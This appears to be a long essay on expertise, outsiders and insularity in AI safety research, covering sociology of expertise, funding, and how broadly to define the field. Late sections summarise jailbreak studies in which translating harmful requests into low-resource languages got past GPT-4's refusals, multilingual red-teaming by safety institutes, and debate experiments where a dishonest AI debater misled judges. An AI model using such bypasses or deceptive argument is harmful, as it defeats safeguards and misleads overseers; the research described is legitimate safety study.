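The arithmetic of averaging applies only if the group counts the newcomer's estimate. Researchers are free to ignore a newcomer's idea, and a field doesn't benefit from a good idea it overlooks. In 2020 Bas Hofstra and colleagues examined how often this happens, using records of about 1.2 million people, nearly everyone who earned a doctorate in the United States between 1977 and 2015. They analysed the text of dissertations by computer and counted a contribution as novel when it linked two scientific concepts for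 the first time. They then checked how often later authors used the same link.

Students whose gender or race was underrepresented in their discipline introduced new links at a higher rate than majority students, but other scholars took up their links less often. Even when their contributions were equally influential, women and members of racial minorities were less likely than others to go on to successful academic careers.

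The higher rate of novelty is some of the better evidence that background and thinking are connected in research, but it does not prove that one causes the other, because students from underrepresented groups may choose different topics or advisers. Counting new pairs of concepts also does not measure whether the links are useful, so lower uptake could partly reflect links that were not worth adopting. Part of the gap may arise because women tended to link concepts from more distant areas, and fewer readers are equipped to use such links. That would not explain the career penalty, because Hofstra and colleagues measured it by comparing people whose work had been equally influential.

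The study suggests that recruiting a wider range of people into AI safety could fail to improve the research, even if the newcomers have different and valuable ideas, because established researchers might keep citing, funding and hiring one another. To check for this, the field could track what happens to newcomers' proposals as well as how many newcomers arrive, for example by recording which proposals get funding or a co-author from an established group.

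## What counts as competence, and who has it

When established researchers ignore a newcomer's proposal, the field loses something only if the newcomer is competent. Competence is the knowledge and skill that a particular contribution requires, so there is no general test for it. Someone who wants to find out how a language model stores facts needs programming, linear algebra and a lot of practice with such models. A parent who testifies that a chatbot gave their daughter dangerous advice needs to have seen the conversation and to report it accurately. Neither is likely to be able to make the other's contribution.

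Most people would accept this when it is put plainly. In practice, people in a technical field can be tempted to use technical skill as the measure of whether anyone is worth hearing, and people who dislike that attitude can be tempted to treat everyone a technology affects as an expert on it.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans tried to avoid both mistakes by sorting expertise into kinds. They started with their own field, where a sociologist studying a group of scientists begins with no expertise in the science. With effort, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. Only rarely does a sociologist gain contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science itself. Collins is the usual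 example of someone with only interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, and according to American Scientist he can discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he cannot do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

AI governance depends heavily on interactional expertise. A civil servant who questions a company about its safety tests needs to notice when an answer is evasive, but doesn't need to be able to build the tests. Collins and Evans suggested that this kind of expertise is what matters in peer review. A reviewer in Physics World disagreed, arguing that a physicist from another specialism would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk about them. The reviewer is probably right about checking technical results, but the objection is weaker when the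 job is to explain those results to a minister.

Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans dislike the phrase "lay expertise", since a layperson is by definition not an expert. They prefer "experience-based experts", meaning people with a specialist ability that no degree recognises. These experts belong to small groups who have learned something difficult. Experience alone is not enough. Collins and Evans point out that long experience of lying in bed makes nobody an expert at it, because anyone could master it immediately. By the same reasoning, they hold that scientists have no special standing on technical questions outside their own specialisms.

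### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

In May 1986, thunderstorms brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the British uplands. The government said at first that there was no risk. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that restrictions covered more than four million sheep on about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom. The last restrictions stayed in place until June 2012.

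Three weeks was a reasonable estimate if the lambs stopped eating caesium. Lambs excrete about half of the caesium in their bodies every 12 days, so a lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, the level officials had found in Cumbria, would then drop below the legal limit of 1,000 in about a week. Government scientists expected new grass to be clean because the soil would bind the caesium. Their model came from lowland clay soils, which do bind it. But caesium stays mobile in acid, peaty upland soils, so the grass took it up and the lambs ate it again.

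Scientists worked out this error over the next two years, as contamination persisted. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* does not report that the farmers spotted it. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that officials who thought mainly in terms of physics had ignored them. So other scientists had the missing knowledge of soil chemistry.

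The farmers' expertise was in sheep and grazing. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium level dropped. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and the farmers knew that a full flock would strip it within days, which would also damage the next year's breeding. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium, scientists spread it at different concentrations on hillside plots and fenced sheep in on each one. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming over open fell would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

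Wynne learned most of this from in-depth interviews with farmers after the event. Such interviews are good for learning what people believe, but they don't reliably show how often people were right, since people remember their successful predictions. The failure of the bentonite trial is stronger evidence than the farmers' confidence, because they had predicted it and could have been proved wrong.

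The farmers had a weaker case about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear site on the nearby coast, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination that the authorities were slow to admit. They noticed that the area still under restrictions formed a crescent close to the site, and one farmer pointed out that steam from its cooling towers drifted onto the same hillsides. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes, about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in old Sellafield material, showed that Sellafield was not the source. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

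The farmers were partly right, more because they distrusted the experts after thirty years of seeing how the authorities behaved than because they knew sheep. Collins and Evans call this kind of distrust "discrimination", which means judging a claim by what one knows of the people who make it. It can be a sensible reason to demand better evidence, but it is no substitute for measuring isotopes. Collins and Evans also credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. This seems too generous, because caesium is invisible and, by Wynne's account, hardly anyone had monitored the high fells before Chernobyl.

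Collins and Evans use the case to separate expertise from the right to a say. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have had a claim to be consulted and compensated, but the farmers would still have had all the useful knowledge of grazing. An AI safety body that invites a contributor should likewise decide whether it is asking for knowledge or recognising an interest, because a person can have either without the other.

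### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

Collins and Evans argue that using the farmers' knowledge required only one side to learn the other's language, and that the scientists could have done so, but the scientists mostly didn't. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) documents how activists in the American AIDS movement of the 1980s learned the scientists' language themselves.

The dispute was about clinical trials, in which researchers typically assign patients at random to a new drug or to a comparison treatment. Epstein identifies four ways in which activists gained a hearing:

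- They learned the vocabulary and methods of medical research.
- They established themselves as the political representatives of people with AIDS.
- They tied ethical arguments to arguments about method.
- They took sides in disputes that researchers were already having about how to run trials.

Arguments over who could enter a trial show how these tactics worked together. Researchers often excluded people who were taking other medicines, because a uniform group makes a drug's effect easier to isolate. Activists thought it cruel to make dying patients give up other treatment. They also objected on scientific grounds that desperate patients would lie about what they were taking or share their pills, making the data less clean than the researchers believed. Even if patients were honest, the activists argued, a trial of such an unusual group might reveal little about the people who would eventually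 use the drug. Some statisticians had been making this last point for years and now had the activists' support.

The activists began by knowing how patients behave and what they will put up with. Any patient might know some of that, but using it to criticise a trial's design took months of study. By the 1990s, treatment activists were full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They also sat as representatives at advisory meetings of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs. In a report otherwise sceptical that AIDS had transformed American institutions, the National Research Council said that the basic methods of medical trials had not faced such searching criticism since randomised trials became standard.

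Seats and votes are evidence that researchers took the activists seriously. This is close to what Epstein calls credibility, the capacity to win support for one's claims and be accepted as someone who can speak for science. Credibility does not guarantee correctness, and on some questions the activists were no better placed to know the answer than anyone else. Many pressed regulators to approve drugs based on immune-cell counts, which change much sooner than death rates do. In 1993 Concorde, a large British and French trial, reported that giving the drug AZT to people without symptoms raised their cell counts but did not help them live longer. Many researchers had also relied on cell counts. Neither experience of the illness nor skill in trial design could have settled the question without a long trial.

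The case is also a poor guide to what most excluded groups can achieve. Epstein stresses that the movement grew out of gay communities that already had organisations, money and a history of challenging medical authority. White, middle-class men dominated these communities, which included doctors, scientists and teachers. People without those advantages may know just as much about their own situation and still never get a seat on a committee. Those who do succeed may lose some of their outside perspective. Collins and Evans mention the suspicion that researchers admitted the activists only after they had started to sound, and perhaps think, like researchers.

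### What a social position can add

Standpoint theory is an attempt to explain why the activists Epstein studied might notice what researchers had missed. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because those who must cope with an institution often see things that the people running it have no need to notice. For example, a delivery rider whose work is assigned by an app finds out what happens when the app wrongly suspends an account, which its designers may never experience.

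So far, the rider only has access to evidence. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie argues that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about how their position shapes what they and others can see. She rejects two claims that critics attribute to standpoint theory: that all members of a group share some fixed nature, and that being disadvantaged automatically makes a person know better. To achieve a standpoint, the rider would have to compare experiences with other riders, find out whether the suspensions follow a pattern, and rule out more ordinary explanations such as expired documents.

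The usual objection is that the theory lets people win arguments by stating their identity. If a social position brings special insight, someone who holds it can claim to be right and tell outsiders who disagree that they can't understand. The objection is stronger because people in the same position often disagree. Nisbet describes a generational divide among the sheep farmers, in which some younger farmers accepted the monitoring as a necessary evil that kept customers confident. It is hard to see which generation would speak for "the farmers' standpoint".

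Defenders reply that the objection targets the automatic version, which Harding and Wylie both reject. In the careful version, an insight still has to stand up to evidence, and outsiders can check it once someone has stated it. A farmer's remark about fences is no more credible because a farmer made it, but a researcher who had started by talking to the farmers would have heard it sooner.

This is a good reply, but it narrows the theory to advice about where to look for evidence and whom to ask early, and it leaves open whether their answers are true. It could also make the theory impossible to test. If a member of a marginalised group turns out to be wrong, a defender can always say that the person had not yet achieved the standpoint. The way to avoid this is to specify beforehand what someone in that position should be able to see, and then check whether they do.

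### Too little credibility and too much confidence

People with relevant knowledge may not be believed. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her examples is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves a Black man who is telling the truth. The jury wrongs him as a source of knowledge and also misjudges the facts.

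Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so a hearer who makes an honest mistake about a stranger's reliability has not committed it. It is unclear whether the scientists in Cumbria did. Wynne thinks they failed to recognise the farmers' expertise because it was passed on by word of mouth and apprenticeship rather than written down in standard form. That could reflect contempt for farmers or merely a habit of trusting documents. The finding that scholars took up new ideas from underrepresented doctoral students less often is similarly ambiguous, because testimonial injustice would produce that pattern but other things might too.

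Correcting the injustice means giving people as much credibility as the evidence supports, which is sometimes little. Reviewers can judge the arguments in a written proposal before they learn who wrote it. Anonymity is much less useful for testimony, because a hearer needs to know whether the speaker was present for the events they describe.

The opposite error is to claim more authority than one has. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires both enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that trespassers lack at least one.

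Few people trespass as flagrantly as Pauling. Ballantyne thinks trespassing happens more often with what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. An expert in one of those fields recognizes part of the question and answers all of it. AI governance consists largely of such questions. One is whether rival governments would keep to a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs. A machine-learning researcher can estimate how many chips a run needs and how easily someone could disguise it, but may not know how governments bargain or why they have cheated on earlier treaties. A researcher who announces that China would never sign, or that a bad enough accident would persuade every government to sign, is trespassing in the same way as a political scientist new to AI who insists that no model could hide its abilities from its testers.

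In a field made up mostly of technically trained people, someone is likely to correct the political scientist quickly, while the researcher's views on China may go unchallenged and even gain weight from the researcher's technical reputation. Bringing in people who know about politics is therefore partly a way to catch existing members' errors. The same standard applies to newcomers. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning also count untrained people who claim knowledge of a field as trespassers.

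Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, but then it is odd that informed people are still arguing. The third is that the trespasser's skills transfer, which does sometimes happen. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. Transferring skills between whole fields is harder, and Ballantyne cites research suggesting that people who fail at it often don't realise. Even when the skills do transfer, the trespasser still lacks the other field's evidence.

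*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, objects that Ballantyne never explains who gets to assign territory to whom and ignores the good that outsiders do. This is a serious objection in AI safety, a young field with no settled owner. Collins and Evans have the same difficulty, since they admit they have almost nothing to say about which fields are relevant to a decision. But Ballantyne accepts that people investigate questions outside their field, and objects only when they answer them confidently. He suggests that experts either learn the other field or lower their confidence. An outsider can follow that advice and still contribute a great deal.

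### Four contributors

A data worker might spend a year labelling violent text so that a company can train a chatbot to refuse to produce it, and then report nightmares and unpaid hours. To give this testimony, the worker needs to know what the tasks were, how long they took, what the employer promised and what happened afterwards, but doesn't need to know machine learning. An investigator can check the account against contracts, task logs, payslips and separate interviews with colleagues. Missing documents should not count against the worker if a confidentiality agreement prevents the worker from sharing them. The worker can't tell from one job how common the harm is across the industry, which takes a survey to establish, or whether the labels made the chatbot any safer. Establishing that the work caused the nightmares may also require a clinician.

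Someone who speaks a language with little written material online might judge a chatbot's answers in that language. They need to be fluent in the right dialect and register, and a speaker who left the country as a child may miss a recent insult. This competence is fairly easy to check. Several speakers can rate the same answers independently, including a few deliberately faulty ones to see who catches them. If the raters disagree, someone should check whether they come from different regions before assuming carelessness. If the chatbot is giving advice about medicines, the speaker can judge whether the sentence is clear and polite, but a nurse who speaks the language is needed to judge whether the dose is safe. Neither can tell from the answers why the model made a mistake, and neither has been chosen to speak for everyone who uses the language.

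The lawyer's case is different because her work spans two fields. Suppose she is drafting a rule that requires AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. She needs contributory expertise in law, including how courts read definitions and what makes a penalty enforceable. She also needs interactional expertise in AI, or she will write an unworkable rule. A duty to report all "unexpected behaviour" would send the regulator too many trivial reports, while a duty to report only injuries would miss a model that escaped its test environment but was stopped before anyone was hurt. A good check is to give engineers at several companies the draft and a set of past incidents, and ask which incidents they would have to report. If their answers differ widely, the definition needs work. Other lawyers can look for loopholes. Drafting the rule well does not qualify her to judge whether a company's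 technical fix will prevent the next incident. How much risk the public should accept is a political question, on which she has the same say as any other citizen.

A philosopher who criticises an alignment proposal is the most likely of the four to be accused of speaking outside their expertise. Suppose the proposal is to train a model on human approval, and the philosopher objects that people approve of flattering falsehoods. The philosopher must know what the proposal claims, what the training rewards, and whether its developers have already answered the objection. One way to check is to have the philosopher restate the proposal and ask the developers whether they recognise it. Another is to ask the philosopher what experimental result would count against the criticism.

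Ballantyne suggests that such critics can stay within their competence by making the claim conditional. The philosopher can argue that if the training rewards approval alone, it will reward some deception, and leave machine-learning researchers to establish whether the training does reward approval alone. How often the trained model would deceive people, and what preventing this would require, are also questions for experiments. A philosopher who wants to answer them can follow the example of Alfred Mele, who learned enough neuroscience to judge whether neuroscientists' experiments supported their claim to have shown that free will is an illusion. The developers have some learning to do as well, since a successful experiment would not show that human approval was the right goal.

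## Shared assumptions, and whose problems count as AI safety

Outsiders need to know what the developers of an alignment proposal take for granted before they can criticise it, but people rarely write these assumptions down. Much of AI safety research, like many respectable fields, grew out of an epistemic community, a network of people with shared beliefs, methods and goals whom others treat as authorities on an issue. Members of such a community also decide which problems are worth solving, so they may want a newcomer's skills but have no interest in the problem the newcomer came to work on.

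### A field that built its own institutions

The longtermist and rationalist movements also shaped this community, alongside effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities, which gave its members a reason to worry about anything that could cut that future short. Rationalism, which grew up around blogs and the online forum LessWrong, aims to improve how people reason, especially under uncertainty. People in all three movements worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss.

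Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and attracted recruits with his essays and a Harry Potter fan fiction. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything to make paperclips. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the subject as fringe. This contributed to the field's insularity, because people who took the subject seriously could expect little support from universities or public funders and so set up their own non-profits, training programmes and places to publish.

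The most detailed account by outsiders is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). The researchers examined the community's forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions to learn how it forms and sustains itself. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that she and four colleagues at Princeton began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They also asked people what working on alignment meant in practice.

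Most of the people Ahmed and colleagues came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. Members then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this is how ideas from a small community came to shape the wider debate about AI. Drawing on the same study, Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a close network that relies on trust and reputation can become a monoculture in which nobody is in a position to notice a shared mistake.

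The study is better evidence of how the community works than of how much of the field belongs to it. A sample that starts from one funder's grants will mostly contain people connected to that funder. The researchers also chose not to examine the rival "AI ethics" community in depth, so they cannot say whether its members are less tightly knit. Ahmed is not neutral either, since she describes the community's fears about AI as speculative in the interview.

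Forecasting offers a partial test of whether the shared beliefs are wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction on other subjects, argue about existential risks for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group changed its estimates much after hearing the other's arguments. Both groups also estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it 8.6% on average and the superforecasters 2.3%, and an AI system did win gold by then. The specialists were less wrong about AI progress, but that doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

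### Dissent and the people who pay for it

The best-known criticism from people working on existential risk is Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021). It starts with the definition used by much of the field, which counts anything that destroys most of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anybody dies. A small, contented humanity that permanently gave up advanced technology might therefore count as a catastrophe. This makes sense only to someone who believes that more happy lives make a better world, that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, and that the far future matters enormously. In a 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't hold these values, so a field that relies on them while speaking for humanity is both philosophically weak and undemocratic.

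Cremer and Kemp also looked at funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk, and it had paid $55 million to set up a single research centre in Washington. When they published, Cremer and Kemp added that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising central figures could cost them funding. They admitted that they did not know whether this fear was justified. Nobody seems to have measured how critics' grant applications fare, so the evidence remains testimony that scholars have this fear. But even a mistaken fear can silence people, and a funder that reads only the papers that reach it would not know what criticism had been withheld.

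Some effective altruists replied that a wide range of moral views lead to the same concern, since hardly anyone is indifferent to human extinction. Others said that the field's unusual membership is just specialisation. They argued that longtermists cluster in existential risk research, people with other values are overrepresented nearly everywhere else, and everyone benefits. The first reply is convincing about extinction but much less so about harder choices, such as how much present benefit to give up for a small reduction in risk. The second is convincing only while the specialists are advising one another, because once they advise governments they are making trade-offs for people who never agreed to their values.

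Some evidence also suggests that funders will pay for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave its two first prizes to essays that challenged common beliefs in the community. One argued that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI were near. The other rejected a popular analogy between AI training and human evolution. But both essays came from people who knew the community's debates well, and an essay arguing that the contest had asked the wrong questions would have had a harder time winning.

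### How far the field has opened up

Applications to the MATS programme rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and university departments report no shortage of students interested in safety. Reaching people who are not already interested may be harder. A reader who commented on the Transformer article agreed that the field is insular and complained that it communicates poorly with the public, through raw technical papers and abstract calculations about billions of future lives.

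Funding for AI safety has grown faster than its sources have diversified. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, roughly what it had given for AI risks in all the years through the end of 2021. This figure was reported by Transformer, which disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Governments have started to contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in 2025, with backing from Canada, Amazon and Anthropic. Much larger sums may follow. The funding platform Manifund ran an essay prize, described in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, partly to find ways to manage a "coming torrent" of money from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's foundation.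 That would add donors, but many of them would have made their fortunes at the companies whose products the research is meant to check.

Day-to-day habits may keep outsiders away more than money does. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to check a stranger. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers discuss their work, people have to earn existing members' trust, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger wrote that researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

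Each of these habits saves time, which is valuable if dangerous systems are close. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months. But some of that time is lost later. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods that NLP already has.

### Making claims that a stranger can check

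As one remedy for the reliance on personal connections, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research that would let an outsider check a claim without first being trusted. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish their code and data, report failures as well as successes, and declare their funding and any privileged access to models. They would match the strength of each claim to the evidence and keep a list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result.

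The requirements rise with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea only has to label it as conjecture, note the uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. A company that relies on a result to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous material, but a committee including an outside expert would have to sign a public record of what the researchers withheld and why, with a date for reviewing the decision.

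To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five simple signs of good practice:

| What the paper contained | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A serious discussion of limitations | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Adequate disclosure of code, data and methods | 1 |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 |

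With only ten papers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. One person did all the coding, and no other machine learning papers were coded for comparison, so the figures don't show that alignment research is worse than other machine learning research. A second exercise scored eight influential papers against the full code, from 0 for absent to 2 for fully met. Navaie says that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his own group averages are 0.75 for papers on training from human feedback and 1 for those on interpretability and robustness. Only the papers on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, scored zero. Partial credit for verification was fairly common, while full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty were absent from all eight papers.

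The code would help outsiders most if somebody paid them to use it. Public data alone won't enable a researcher in Accra to repeat an expensive experiment. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and that a lottery choose which important claims get checked. The lottery is a good idea because nobody can steer it towards friends. The provision for access to sensitive material is weaker. The code would restrict access to "vetted" third parties, and the people doing the vetting may well favour colleagues they already know.

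Better checking also does not change which topics researchers choose. Every paper in a field could meet all eight principles even if none addressed a problem that matters a great deal to people outside the field.

### The case for a wider subject

Including more people and widening the subject are separate steps. A Kenyan researcher can join an interpretability team without changing what it studies, and a Californian team can start testing chatbots in Swahili without changing its members. People argue about the two steps together because newcomers often bring their own research problems, and established researchers may tell them that those problems belong to another field.

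In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Bias, privacy and misinformation would then be AI safety problems as much as a model deceiving its developers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see no good reason to sort harms into safety and non-safety before asking how serious each one is.

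Lazar and Nelson make a more political argument in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short piece in *Science*. They argue that an AI system can do exactly what its developer wants and still hurt people, because of what the developer wants or how an institution uses it. Technical work alone therefore can't make AI safe, and no group of experts, least of all technologists by themselves, should decide which harms count. The argument combines two claims that need different support. The claim that harm depends on institutions is empirical, and it favours hiring people who study institutions. The claim about who should decide would hold even if the people consulted knew nothing that the experts didn't.

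Another reason to define AI safety broadly is that many researchers already work on it without mentioning extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a large body of work on practical problems with current systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model. They argue that treating safety as a branch of existential risk excludes these researchers, misleads the public about the field, and gives people who doubt the extinction scenarios a reason to resist safety measures. The review is good evidence that such work exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is across the field, because a search for peer-reviewed papers will miss much of what existential risk researchers post on forums and company websites.

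Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They point out that researchers don't agree on a definition, which makes progress hard to measure, and that whoever defines "general" also chooses whose tasks matter. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. This is reasonable advice on what to build, but it is less helpful to safety researchers, who have to study the systems that companies are actually building. Several of those companies are pursuing AGI regardless of these objections.

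### The case for keeping it narrow

People who want a narrow field usually begin by arguing that expertise is scarce. Few researchers can test whether a model is hiding its abilities, while many more can work on copyright or privacy. If a safety institute with thirty staff takes on every harm from AI, its staff can spend just a fraction of their time on the problem that only they can work on.

They also worry about standards, because a company can call almost any improvement safety research once "safety" covers everything good. Ren and colleagues documented something like this in *Safetywashing* (2024), which compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose almost automatically as models became generally more capable, so developers could report progress on safety without having worked on it. However, one of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests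 whether models repeat common falsehoods. It came from within the alignment community, which suggests that keeping the field narrow does not prevent poor measurement.

The remaining worry is that a wider agenda would reduce the field's urgency. Direct evidence is scarce, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about bias or misinformation. Attention to one AI risk may therefore take less away from others than both sides assume. However, the experiments measured only what members of the public think after reading a headline. Funders have fixed budgets, so money spent on one risk does leave less for others.

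The best reply to the narrow view is Kasirzadeh's argument in *Two types of AI existential risk* that catastrophe might come from one powerful system seizing control, but might also build up gradually. Manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could weaken a society until an ordinary shock brings it down. If so, a person studying election deepfakes may already be working on existential risk. Defenders of a narrow field can answer that almost any social problem might contribute to such a collapse, so the argument doesn't help funders decide what to fund first.

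That answer seems right, and it suggests that the dispute is partly about a label. Calling work on bias "AI safety" requires very little, but moving a scarce specialist onto it means giving up other valuable work they could do. That decision needs its own argument about how bad the harm is, how many others are working on it and whether the specialist would be good at it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body may reasonably specialise like this if some other body has the staff and powers to deal with what it leaves out.

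The AI safety and AI ethics research communities would currently struggle even to divide the work between them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship across more than 6,000 papers. It shows that researchers in both fields mostly collaborate within their own community, and that the links between the two are few and fragile.

### What widening has added so far

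*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most pressing AI risks for the continent include deepfakes in elections, dependence on foreign companies that extract African data, a shortage of computing power, job losses and environmental damage. It notes that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute and proposes creating one for the continent. It also proposes an annual forum under the African Union, public education, a policy focus on the people most exposed to harm, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

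Few of these risks are new. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a review by experts from some 30 countries, already covered manipulation of public opinion, job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The African agenda mainly ranks them differently. It treats a shortage of computing power as a danger in itself, because a country that cannot run or inspect the systems it depends on can't check whether they are safe. A laboratory in San Francisco might instead see the shortage as a way to slow dangerous development. The agenda is a legitimate statement of priorities, but it does not measure how common or severe the harms are. The language tests could provide some of those measurements if anyone builds them.

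Testing in more languages has already produced new knowledge. In 2023, Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. An attacker who tried several such languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests, but the training had not carried over to these languages. The researchers used Google Translate and needed no Zulu speakers, so the discovery depended on widening the choice of subject rather than the group of people doing the research.

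Government safety institutes then ran a larger test that did depend on speakers of the languages tested. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two openly available models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The test used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers and human reviewers checked them.

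The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The finding about the grader is more useful because developers rely on such graders to test models cheaply. A developer who uses one in Telugu without checking its judgments against those of Telugu speakers may not know whether the model is safe or the grader is wrong. The participants also found that literal translation was not enough, since a prompt has to make sense where people speak the language, and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions. The sample was small, with two models and ten languages, but English speakers alone could not have learned most of this.

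The evidence for bringing more academic disciplines into alignment is mixed. More than half of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gathers experts' views on how well research with human participants suits AI safety and what obstacles it faces. Both report opinions about what might help. The PIBBSS fellowship brings in researchers from fields such as biology and social science, also in the hope that this will help.

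In at least one case, methods from the behavioural sciences exposed a real flaw in a leading AI safety proposal before anyone had built the system. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell considered a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge which is right, even on a subject the person doesn't understand. The proposal works only if honest arguments tend to win. Irving and Askell pointed out that people could test this by playing all the parts themselves, without waiting for advanced AI. Researchers at OpenAI ran debates of this kind on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could build a many-step argument that both debaters knew contained a mistake, but the honest debater could not find the mistake in time to convince the judge.

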